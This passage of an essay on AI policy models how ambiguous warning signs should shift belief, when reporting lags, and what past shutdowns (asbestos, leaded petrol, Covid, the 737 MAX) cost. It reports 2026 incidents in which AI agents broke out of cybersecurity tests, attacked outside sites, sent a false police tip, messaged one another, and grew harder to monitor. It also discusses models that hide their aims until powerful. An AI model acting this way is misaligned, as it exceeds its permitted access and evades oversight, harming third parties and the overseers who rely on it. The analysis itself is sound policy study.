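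How likely a danger must be to justify a shutdown depends partly on how much harm the shutdown itself would do. Suppose a shutdown would do 1 unit of harm and prevent 10 units if the danger is real. It is worth ordering once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. If dependence on AI raises the harm from the shutdown to 5 units, the chance must exceed 50%, and at 9 units it must exceed 90%.

The report came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Since then there has been more evidence, and the harder problem has been agreeing on what it means.

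### Adding up ambiguous signs

Bayes' rule shows how many ambiguous signs it would take to convince someone that AI is dangerous. Suppose someone starts the year thinking there is a 5% chance that it is, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each sign that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous than if it isn't doubles the odds. After eight such signs, the odds are 256 to 19, or about 93%. If each sign is only 1.2 times as likely, eight of them raise the probability to 18%, and it takes 29 to pass 90%.

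| Independent signs | Belief if each is 2 times as likely | Belief if each is 1.2 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 17% | 7% |
| 4 | 46% | 10% |
| 8 | 93% | 18% |
| 29 | Over 99.9% | 91% |

A government that needs 10% certainty can act after two of the stronger warning signs, one that needs 50% must wait for five, and one that needs 90% must wait for eight.

This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that if we knew whether AI is dangerous, seeing one sign would not change the chance of seeing the next. That assumption fails if the signs share an innocent explanation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that cybersecurity exams make even harmless models break into things. Then a long run of break-ins has at least a 20% chance of happening if AI is safe. Its chance if AI is dangerous is at most 100%, which is five times as high, so the whole run cannot raise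 a 5% belief that AI is dangerous above 21%. Even after a hundred more break-ins in the same kind of exam, going above that limit would take a different kind of evidence.

In all three incidents of the summer, a model was trying to pass a cybersecurity test with some of its usual safeguards off, and Mythos 5 was involved in two of them. The discoveries were also linked, since Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had found some. But Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, so OpenAI's announcement in July cannot have caused them. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models separately, though with broadly similar methods.

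Some later incidents are less closely related. Haiku 4.5 was not taking a cybersecurity exam when it sent its false murder tip, and neither the exams nor a faulty internet connection obviously explains the email scripts. A fair reader might therefore reduce the dozens of disclosures in 2026 to three or four independent signs: the exam break-ins at OpenAI and at Anthropic (which partly overlap), the misbehaviour on ordinary websites, and the scripts. If each sign is twice as likely when AI is dangerous as when it is not, a 5% belief that AI is dangerous should have risen to between 30% and 46%. At that pace, it would take two to three years to pass 90%. If each sign is only 1.2 times as likely, it would take seven to ten years.

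Those estimates depend heavily on whether "dangerous" means that today's models sometimes break rules to complete a task or that future models will resist people who try to shut them down. The attack on Hugging Face nearly proved the first claim but is much weaker evidence for the second. Anthropic found no evidence in its incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own. People who disagree about what the events of July showed may mean different things by "dangerous".

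The calculation also has to include good news. A result that is half as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe cancels one sign that is twice as likely. The research model stopped its attack on its own, which is evidence of this kind, though perhaps weak. Companies investigate break-ins more closely than uneventful runs, and newspapers rarely report that a model behaved well, so someone who relies only on news reports will become too alarmed.

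### Why evidence may arrive late

Evidence cannot change a government's mind until somebody notices it and makes it public. The delays in 2026 varied widely.

| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 16 July | 5 days | OpenAI |
| Unauthorised actions in the British test | Noticed on 28 July | 4 August | 7 days | Eurasia Review |
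| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days | Associated Press |
| Access to Australian health portal | June | 23 September | About 3 months | Fladgate |
| Earliest of Anthropic's break-ins | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic |
| Attempted break-in at a Canadian government website | 28 May | 28 September | 4 months | Associated Press |

A victim or a government tester noticed two of the incidents at the time, and the public learned of both within a week. The others took about three to four months to become public. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins, so without the company's search, the break-ins might never have come to light.

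At 8 to 12 percentage points a year, the share of firms using AI would rise by only two or three points during a three-month delay. The bigger risk is that nobody notices the evidence, or that those who do fail to understand it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and they restarted the exams that led to the attack.

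Warning signs could become harder to notice. If agents are growing more difficult to monitor, as Taylor and colleagues found, incident counts could fall while the danger rises. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister in a letter on 30 November that governments may therefore learn late what the best models can do. One of these internal models was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

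Closing the gap that allowed an incident can also hide the underlying problem. Anthropic can prevent the same break-in by making sure its exams have no internet connection, but a model that would attack a real company if it had the chance would still do so. The warning signs stop, and people may take this as proof that the danger has passed. Retraining the model to stop even when it could continue would be better, but from outside the two fixes can look the same until the model finds another gap.

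### Why evidence may arrive early

Tests can reveal a model's dangers before anyone depends on it. Developers remove safeguards in cybersecurity exams to find out the worst a model could do. The 2026 exams did some harm to outsiders, but they revealed the behaviour of models, including some that no customer had ever used. A government that acted on those results could have restricted an internal research model at almost no cost to the economy.

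Companies no longer control all the evidence. The research group Transluce discovered the attempts on the Canadian website and found them consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, though it could not confidently trace them to the company. METR and Redwood Research, two other independent groups, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models in July. Rivals can also speed up the discovery of warning signs. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's admission, found the break-ins within another day or so, and urged other companies to search too. By the end of September, Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures, according to Fladgate. Elon Musk has proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release.

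New rules should shorten the delays. On 10 October a White House task force told companies to report rogue agents to the federal government immediately or face consequences, according to TRT Haber. That month the European Union sent OpenAI and Anthropic the first requests under its AI Act, about break-ins by their agents (Linford, 2026, *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents*). American security agencies also published a voluntary definition of a "control incident", in which a highly capable agent breaches its limits without an operator or an attacker directing it. Countries still have no common record of such failures and near misses, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. Bills before legislatures would add further duties, and wider use of AI will produce evidence that tests cannot.

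A duty to report incidents helps only if companies look for them. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents may have exceeded acceptable bounds. A company that searched less thoroughly would have less to report and would appear safer.

### Sceptics and changes of opinion

The Associated Press reports that some critics blame the developers rather than the models, arguing that many of the incidents were ordinary security lapses. Anthropic's account of its open internet connection partly supports them. But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why they then attacked strangers or why some continued after recognising that the targets were real.

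AI Central's *Profitable Panic* goes through the incidents one at a time and finds that each "deflated" on inspection. A spam filter caught the false murder tip before any police officer read it, and the unauthorised edits that OpenAI's agents made to Wikimedia's sites changed nothing that readers could see. It adds that the media ignore the times when AI works normally, and that alarm benefits the leading companies, which might welcome rules that hold back their competitors.

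The argument about normal operation has some force, since Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, and those models lacked the safeguards that ordinary customers get. But companies run agents many times, and at that rate a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins. Examining each incident separately is more misleading. An innocent explanation weakens a warning sign without making it worthless, and a reader who dismisses every weak sign will never be persuaded by any number of them. Dismissing them all is justified only if the incidents share one innocent explanation, and the spam filter and the unaltered Wikipedia page explain why the harm was small but don't explain why the agents misbehaved.

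The companies' motives also deserve suspicion, but some of their actions cost them money. In September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns. This delay is more convincing than an essay about risk, because a company gives up revenue when it delays a product. AI Central replies that OpenAI kept its existing products running throughout.

In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, citing the attack on Hugging Face. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the idea. According to Fladgate, this was the first time the leaders of the four top laboratories had publicly backed a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already have good reasons to move at a safe pace. Amodei also asked for an exemption from competition law so that the companies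 could coordinate, but the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, America's competition regulator, was "deeply suspicious" of the request.

Safety researchers spoke more bluntly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that significant losses of control were already happening. But both were working on the problem before July, so their alarm is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Sceptics changing their minds would be much stronger evidence, but the public statements of autumn 2026 include few examples. Statements by prominent people also don't show how far public opinion has moved. Measuring that would take polls that asked the same question before and after the summer.

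The incidents provided only ambiguous evidence. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" in his September speech to the United Nations. Yet on 29 September he had six AI company heads sign a voluntary safety accord, and his task force issued its reporting order less than two weeks later. As with the suspension of Fable 5 in June, the American government was willing to take modest measures while the evidence was still in dispute.

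## Does wider use of AI produce the evidence about its dangers?

Slowing the adoption of AI would limit the disruption from a shutdown, but it might also delay the evidence that could justify one. A government that holds adoption back until it has proof could wait a very long time if the dangers appear only when many people use AI. If researchers can find the dangers without wide use, the government gains time and gives up only some of AI's benefits.

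People can discover a technology's effects by using it more, which is called *learning by doing*, or simply as time passes, even if few people use it, which is called *learning by waiting*. A school learns by doing if it lets pupils write essays with a chatbot and sees whether their exam results suffer. It learns by waiting if it keeps chatbots out while psychologists run experiments elsewhere. Waiting delays the benefits, while learning by doing risks spreading a harmful technology that people cannot easily give up.

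### An example with two periods

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. Full use for one period brings a gain of 10 if AI is safe and a loss of 60 if it is dangerous, for an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. A government can adopt AI now and use it for two periods, or wait and decide again before the second period.

If nobody can undo adoption, adopting now is worth 3 + 3 = 6, because anything the government learns after the first period comes too late. If it waits and learns whether AI is safe without anyone using it, it can adopt in the second period only if AI is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But if the government can learn this only from use, waiting teaches it nothing, and adopting in the second period is worth 3.

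Now suppose that people can undo adoption without loss and that one period of use reveals whether AI is safe. Adopting now is worth 3 in the first period. In the second, the government keeps AI if it is safe and withdraws it if it is dangerous, which is worth 9, for a total of 12.

| Can people undo adoption? | What reveals the truth | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting one period |
|---|---|---|---|
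| No | Time | 6 | 9 |
| No | Use | 6 | 3 |
| Yes | Time | 12 | 9 |
| Yes | Use | 12 | 3 |

In this example, reversibility matters more than speed. If adoption is permanent, the better choice depends on how people learn, and a government that guesses wrong loses 3. If people can undo adoption, adopting now is better under both ways of learning, and it is worth 6 more than permanent adoption.

Adopting AI at a moderate speed does not make up for being unable to reverse it. Suppose adoption is permanent, only using AI reveals whether it is dangerous, and the chance of discovering a real danger equals the share of the economy that uses AI. The best share in the first period is then three-quarters, which is worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 in that period. In the second, there is a 7.5% chance that the government has discovered a danger and is stuck with three-quarters of the harm (−45), a 2.5% chance that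 it has missed the danger and expands to full use (−60), and a 90% chance that AI is safe (10). The second period therefore averages 4.125, for a total of 6.375, barely more than the 6 from adopting AI everywhere at once.

In practice, undoing adoption causes some loss, k. Adopting now is then worth 12 − 0.1 × k, because the government loses k only in the 10% of cases where AI is dangerous. At k = 30, adopting now is worth 9, the same as waiting for time to reveal whether AI is dangerous. At k = 60, withdrawing dangerous AI is as bad as keeping it, and adopting now is worth only 6 again. Growing dependence and hysteresis both raise k.

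### If waiting teaches

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a new technology's dangers by waiting. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, which would damage every sector using it and leave some of them unable to switch back. The disaster would do more damage if the technology were more capable.

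As long as no disaster happens, people grow more confident that none is coming. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O/(ρ − gO) + (δ − 1) × N/(ρ − gN)]

where N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies. The left side is what the sector gains today by switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, multiplied by everything it would then lose in the future.

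| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Current probability that a disaster is coming | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which it strikes, if it is coming | 5%, or once in 20 years on average |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| δ | Yearly damage, as a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate | 4% |
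| gO | Yearly growth with the old technology | 2% |
| gN | Yearly growth with the new technology | 2.6% or 3.8% |

With these values, it is best for the economy to take about 40 years to switch completely if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Most of the switching comes late. At the lower growth rate, the formula implies that about 3% of sectors have switched after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. Forty years without a disaster would reduce the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 3%.

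A better technology should spread more slowly because a trapped sector's losses grow along with the technology. Discounted at 4%, a yearly loss that grows at 2.6% adds up to about 71 times its first-year value, while one that grows at 3.8% adds up to 500 times. The loss from delaying adoption by a few years is small by comparison. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate. The result also depends on large damages. If a disaster would destroy less than the new technology produces, faster growth makes faster adoption better.

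Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms left to themselves switch to AI too early, because other people bear part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would have no reason to hold back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use by sector, or keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the estimated risk has fallen.

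Their conclusion depends on the assumption that people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. But they accept that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Early adoption might also increase the risk.

### If use teaches

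In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite. His model has two periods, like the example above, and the chance of discovering a real danger equals the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period. A 10% belief that AI is dangerous falls to about 5% if half the economy adopts AI and nothing goes wrong, but stays at 10% if nobody adopts it.

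Gans finds that the chance to learn is a reason to adopt AI sooner when people can undo adoption. With the example's payoffs, a government that could learn nothing should adopt AI only if the chance of danger is below about 14%. A government that learns from use and can withdraw AI afterwards should try it if that chance is up to 25%. It expects a loss in the first period, but what it learns is worth enough to make up for the loss.

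If adoption is permanent, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. An optimist who puts the danger at 10% would adopt AI across the whole economy if there were nothing to learn, but does slightly better by stopping at three-quarters for now. A pessimist who puts it at 15% expects full use to lose 0.5 a period, and would never adopt AI if there were nothing to learn. With the chance to learn, permanently committing half the economy is worth 1.5 over the two periods, because if nothing goes wrong, the pessimist's estimated danger falls to 8% and full use becomes worthwhile.

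Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and doubts that it can reveal harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and disruption to schools, because these depend on how millions of people respond to AI. An experiment may show that a chatbot makes pupils lazier this term, but not how teaching would change over ten years to make use of it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his study, concludes that a pause is worthwhile only if people learn about the harms during it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends replacing a pause with small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

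A central question in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is how small such an experiment can be. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or first try it on a limited number of users, called *beta testing*. The chance that the trial produces useful information is (m/κ)^a, where m is the number of users and κ is the number that guarantees a result. Because a is below 1, each additional user raises this chance by less than the one before. If κ is one million and the trial has 10,000 users, the chance is 10% when a is 0.5 and 63% when a is 0.1. In the second case, society can learn a good deal with almost no adoption.

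Guerreiro and colleagues find that when the possible harm to others is large and uncertain, the regulator should limit the first release, then use the results to approve the system or withdraw it. Taxes on expected or actual harm work less well, because developers tend to be more optimistic than the public and regulators cannot see what developers believe. A tax on harm will not deter a developer who is sure that a product is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, concluded instead that neither testing nor approval was enough and that testing worked best when developers were also liable for harm. The two versions therefore agree more on limiting the first release than on how to enforce the limit.

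In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, partly to learn about the risks before a wider release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, considers the risks real but thinks the only way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn".

The recommendation depends on being able to withdraw the system after the trial. If nobody can reverse a release, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule is to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, and the trial has no purpose. This is too pessimistic for many real cases, because even if the first 10,000 users are stuck with a harmful system, everyone else can still refuse it, as Gans's model allows.

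### A speed limit that responds to evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and learns as the scale grows and as time passes. It can stop at any point but can never scale back down. The firm takes more risk than society would like, either because other people suffer part of the harm or because the firm keeps an outsized share of the gains. The government may know less than the firm about the dangers, and does not know how the firm learns or exactly how much risk the firm will accept.

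Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, in which the government caps how much the firm can scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. For example, a government might let AI agents approve 5% of bank loans this year and 15% next year, but keep the cap at 5% if the agents begin to misbehave.

Their first theorem shows that no rule can guarantee society a better worst-case result than a well-chosen speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. The right limit follows the path the government would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. If the firm knows nothing more than the government, no rule can do better than that. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the limit. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any bad news that makes it hold back is a good reason for society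 to hold back too.

The second theorem, which requires a finite number of possible scales, shows that an adaptive speed limit is the only rule with such a guarantee that the government would still want to follow later. A rule that sets the same cap but also pays the firm to expand up to it can offer the same guarantee at the start. Later, the government would want to cancel the payments, because without them a firm that received bad news would be more likely to stop early. A firm that expected this change could exploit it. An adaptive speed limit avoids this problem because the government never has a better rule to switch to.

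Neither theorem establishes how fast is safe. The right cap depends on the government's beliefs about the danger, so officials who disagree about the danger will also disagree about the cap. The second theorem also assumes a government that consistently pursues society's interests, so it does not cover a new government with different aims or ministers who give in to lobbying. And because the firm cannot scale down its use of AI, the cap can only stop AI from spreading further. A speed limit therefore has to slow firms down before they become dependent, when the evidence is probably still weak.

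### Where ordinary use teaches little

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster are reassuring because a disaster that is coming takes only 20 years to strike on average. Suppose instead that dangerous AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that AI is dangerous would still put it at 9.9% after ten years without a catastrophe. If doubling the use of AI also doubled the yearly chance of catastrophe, they would put it at 9.8%. People would learn very little about this danger from wider use, while their dependence on AI could grow a great deal in those ten years.

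A misaligned system that behaves well until it is powerful would be even harder to detect through use. A year without incidents would be just as likely with such a system as with a safe one, so by Bayes' rule it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. People may still come to trust the system and give it more of their work.

The two-period example can include this problem. Let s be the chance that a period of use reveals a real danger, and let k again be the cost of undoing adoption. As long as k is no more than 60, adopting now is worth

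6 + s × (6 − 0.1 × k)

If use always reveals the danger and adoption can be undone without loss, adopting now is worth 12, as before. If use never reveals the danger, adopting now is worth 6 however easily people could undo it, because they would never find out that they should. If use reveals the danger half the time, adopting now is worth at most 9, no better than waiting for time to reveal the truth. Being able to undo adoption therefore helps only if people can also discover the danger. Deeper integration makes adoption harder to undo (a higher k), but wider use makes discovery more likely (a higher s) only for dangers that show up in ordinary work.

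Even this formula assumes clearer evidence than real warning signs usually provide. In the example, as in Gans's model, people either discover the danger for certain or see no sign of it. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for ambiguous evidence, and for new information that changes the meaning of old results. For instance, if a powerful model turned out to have been hiding its aims, years of good behaviour by its predecessors would look less reassuring.

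### What people can learn without wide use

The best-documented break-ins of 2026 came from tests, not from wide use. For misaligned behaviour, this supports Acemoglu and Lensman's view that people can learn without wide adoption, and weakens Altman's claim that shipping products is the only way to learn. But researchers had to build the models, test them and search the records, not just wait, and a pause that stopped this work would have produced much less evidence.

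Koh and Sanguanmoo use one measure of scale for both development and deployment, but a government can treat them differently. If it slowed deployment while companies kept testing new models, evidence could grow without much new dependence. If it slowed development as well, researchers would have fewer new models to test. But testing more powerful models is itself risky, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

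Gans argues that tests work best when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. A misaligned model may behave differently once people are using it. Testers also cannot easily reproduce what happens when a whole profession stops practising its skills, or when thousands of agents from rival companies interact. For harms like these, Gans is probably right that people will learn most from real use.

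Rarer faults take more use to occur, and someone still has to notice them. If a fault were as common in ordinary work as break-ins were in Anthropic's tests (one in 23,500 runs), it would have a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 70,000 runs. A pilot in which 700 people each gave the AI 100 tasks could provide that many. A fault that occurred once in 100 million runs would need about 300 million runs for the same chance, which only wide use could provide.

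People can use AI widely without becoming very dependent on it. If millions used it for work they can still do themselves, they would reveal many rare faults and could still stop using it easily. But if a danger appears only when AI controls payments, weapons or power grids, people would have to give AI that control to observe the danger in real use. Testers can simulate a bank or power grid instead, but the results are reliable only if the model cannot tell that it is in a simulation or would behave the same way if it could.

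## How much cost have governments accepted to stop a danger?

In 2020 governments shut shops, schools and borders within weeks of learning that a new virus was spreading. Britain took a century to ban asbestos after one of its own factory inspectors warned that the dust was injuring workers, although a ban would have cost the country far less than a lockdown. Governments' willingness to act against a danger must therefore depend on more than the cost.

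Precedents only put bounds on that threshold. If a government accepts a measure that costs 1% of output, its threshold is at least 1%. If it refuses the measure, its threshold is probably lower, though it may have refused for another reason.

### Dangers that governments stopped quickly

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and that the fall in economic activity cost nearly 4% of GDP. Government orders caused only part of that loss. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, whose work Jones cites, used phone location records to compare neighbouring areas under different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, but legal orders accounted for only 7 of those points. Most people stayed away because they were afraid. If lost output followed the same pattern,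 the orders cost about 0.5% of GDP. This estimate is crude because many people who stopped visiting shops kept working from home.

On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land, about an hour after the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center. Officials did not know how many more hijackers there were. Flights resumed two days later. The order stopped an entire industry, but two days of flights are a tiny share of a year's output.

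The same agency moved more slowly over the Boeing 737 MAX. When one crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA told pilots how to handle the suspected fault and let the rest keep flying. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days after that, later than most other regulators. The American grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing around $20 billion, about a fifth of its revenue in 2018. But airlines had fewer than 400 of these aircraft, under 2% of the world's airliners, and could fly other types.

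In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which got nearly 30% of its electricity from reactors. As each reactor stopped for routine inspection, the authorities delayed its restart, and by May 2012 none was running. The extra imported fuel cost about 3.6 trillion yen in 2013, or 0.7% of Japan's GDP. Germany, which faced no tsunamis, took eight of its 17 reactors out of service in 2011 and closed the last three in 2023. An earlier German government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002.

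### Dangers that governments left for decades

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, traces what authorities knew about 14 hazards and when they acted. Most of its cases are warnings that went unheeded, so they are better evidence of how delay happens than of how often it happens. A second volume, published in 2013, also examines about 80 supposed false alarms.

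Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the first warning to 1898, when the British inspector Lucy Deane described the harm done by the dust's sharp, glass-like particles. In 1930 a government inquiry found lung disease in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the industry. The government introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only parts of manufacturing, and inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them in 37 years. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal within a year, but Britain did not adopt a full ban until 1998. Waiting for evidence therefore explains much of the delay before 1964 but very little of the 34 years that followed.

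The long gap between breathing asbestos dust and falling ill helped the industry. Lung cancer took 20 to 25 years to appear and mesothelioma about 40. By the time doctors could show what the dust of the 1930s had done, factories were cleaner, and owners could argue that the danger had passed, which nobody could disprove for another few decades. Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, but asbestos cartels worked to hold them back. Asbestos also stayed cheap because sick workers, their families and health services bore much of its cost. According to a Dutch estimate cited by Gee and Greenberg, a ban in 1965, rather than 1993, would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders.

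New York State acted quickly against leaded petrol. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee describe how about a dozen workers making the additive died in the 1920s, some after violent hallucinations, and the state banned the fuel. Industry and officials then treated the deaths as a factory problem, and a government study paid for by General Motors reported no risk to the public. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that slow poisoning would go unnoticed until leaded petrol was "in nearly universal use". The United States and Europe phased out the fuel 50 to 70 years after his warning.

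According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, an alcohol additive that worked as well as lead was available from the start, although executives falsely claimed that there was no alternative. Catalytic converters eventually helped to remove lead from American gasoline, because lead ruins the platinum they use to clean car exhaust. The Oxford Lead Symposium adds that regulators also cited health because they feared that someone would invent a converter that tolerated lead. It says the regulators won after the industry fought them up to the Supreme Court.

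Fossil fuels are the closest precedent for deep dependence. Scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1965 that carbon dioxide from burning them could change the climate. Most governments acknowledged the problem when they signed a climate convention in 1992, yet fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. An abrupt ban would have stopped most transport, heating and food production. Governments have instead accepted taxes, targets and subsidies for alternatives.

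### The ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) describes consumer boycotts so effective that companies replaced CFC sprays before several governments restricted them. But manufacturers promoted other uses of CFCs, such as in electronics, and total emissions were rising quickly again by 1985, the year British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut by 1998. In 1990 and 1992 they strengthened it into a complete ban.

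Patent evidence suggests that this success did not come from having substitutes ready, though people often explain it that way. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counts American patents that mention 14 promising substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the number was not rising. Compared with patents on similar industrial chemicals, they then rose by about 400%, or by 135% under a more cautious method. The increase was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have filed a burst of patents right after the treaty.

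Cheap substitutes existed for the CFCs in spray cans, and companies could easily cut some of their other CFC use by recycling. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning was much harder. The treaty began with cuts that industry thought it could manage. Those cuts gave companies a reason to develop substitutes for the remaining uses, which made the later ban affordable. Governments therefore did not have to accept the full cost of a ban in 1987.

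### What separates the quick cases from the slow ones

Delay in the table runs from the first credible warning, or from the triggering event, to the main measure.

| Case | Cost | Evidence at the time | Delay | Substitutes | How visible the harm was | How long the measure lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions, US | Part of a loss of nearly 4% of GDP | Strong on deaths, weak on which measures worked | Under 3 months | Home working, for some jobs | Full hospitals, daily death counts | Weeks or months at a time |
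| Closure of US airspace | All civil flights | Attacks under way | About an hour | Road and rail for shorter trips | Nearly 3,000 deaths, partly on live television | 2 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX, US | Under 2% of the world's airliners | Two similar crashes | 3 days after the second, over 4 months after the first | Other aircraft | 346 deaths | 20 months |
| Japan's reactors | About 0.7% of GDP in 2013 | One severe accident | 14 months until all had stopped | Imported gas, coal and oil | Explosions and evacuations | Years, with most restarts after 2015 |
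| Germany's reactors | 22% of electricity in 2010 | An accident abroad | Days for the first, 12 years for the last | Coal, gas, renewables | The same explosions, on television | Permanent |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Low for sprays, uncertain for refrigeration | Theory in 1974, ozone hole in 1985 | 13 years | Ready for sprays, mostly developed later for the rest | A striking hole, but no identifiable victims | Permanent |
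| Asbestos, UK | Most of one industry | Lung disease by 1930, cancer by 1964 | 100 years | For most uses by the 1970s | Deaths decades after exposure | Permanent |
| Leaded petrol, US | One profitable additive, changes at refineries | A known poison, disputed at low doses | About 50 years | Alcohol, from the start | Workers' deaths visible, harm to children hidden | Permanent |
| Fossil fuels | About four-fifths of the world's energy | Official warning in 1965, wide agreement by the 1990s | 60 years so far | Expensive until the 2010s | Gradual, hard to trace to any one source | Partial limits only |

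The cost to the whole country is a poor guide to how quickly governments acted. The pandemic restrictions were among the most expensive measures on the list, and governments adopted them in weeks. Britain was slow to act on asbestos, although it was a small part of the economy. Turner Brothers, a leading manufacturer, made nearly £9 million in its best year, 1965, which was a few hundredths of one percent of national output. Of the slow cases, only fossil fuels would have been ruinously expensive to give up. Who bears the cost seems to matter more. An asbestos company stood to lose everything and fought hard against a ban, while the people a ban would have protected did not yet know they would fall ill.

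Visible deaths explain more. They came before the airspace closure, the MAX grounding, the lockdowns and New York's ban on leaded petrol, which dealt only with the visible part of that danger. But nobody was known to have died of radiation when Japan and Germany stopped their reactors. The Open University notes that governments also agreed the ozone treaty before they had evidence tying the hole to CFCs or any definitive example of damage to people or ecosystems. A sudden, easily pictured event may be enough even without deaths. The deaths from asbestos involved no such event.

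Substitutes were neither necessary nor sufficient for quick action. Governments were slow to ban asbestos and leaded petrol, which had substitutes, but quick to cancel flights and close restaurants, most of which had none. Substitutes do seem to affect how long a measure lasts. Every permanent ban in the table replaced a product with something that did roughly the same job, while the measures that left people without a substitute ended within days or were lifted and reimposed over months.

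In most of the quick cases, governments expected the measure to be temporary. Officials presented the airspace closure and the first lockdowns as brief, and the MAX was to fly again once Boeing had fixed it. Japan never decided to abandon nuclear power permanently. Germany did, but it had substitutes and gave itself until 2022. People can also be wrong about when a measure will end, as they were in 2020, and a government may agree to a series of short extensions even if it would have refused the full duration at the start.

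It also matters who has the burden of proof under the law. Regulators could ground an aircraft until its maker proved it safe, but companies could sell asbestos until somebody proved it dangerous. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, with its statutory triggers, would bring the rules for AI closer to those for aviation.

Nine cases are too few to show which factor matters most, especially since several factors occur together. In these cases, when the harm was sudden and visible and an end was expected, governments accepted losses of roughly 0.5% to 4% of a year's output, depending on how much of the pandemic loss is attributed to them. When the harm was slow and disputed, they refused measures that would have cost the country very little. Permanently withdrawing all frontier models, with no good substitute and no visible disaster, would be harder to get accepted than anything governments have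 done quickly.

### If governments only weighed costs

A government that only weighed costs would order a shutdown if

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if it stays in use, e is the share of that probability that the shutdown would remove, L is the loss in a catastrophe and C is the cost of the shutdown. The smallest risk that justifies acting is then C ÷ (e × L).

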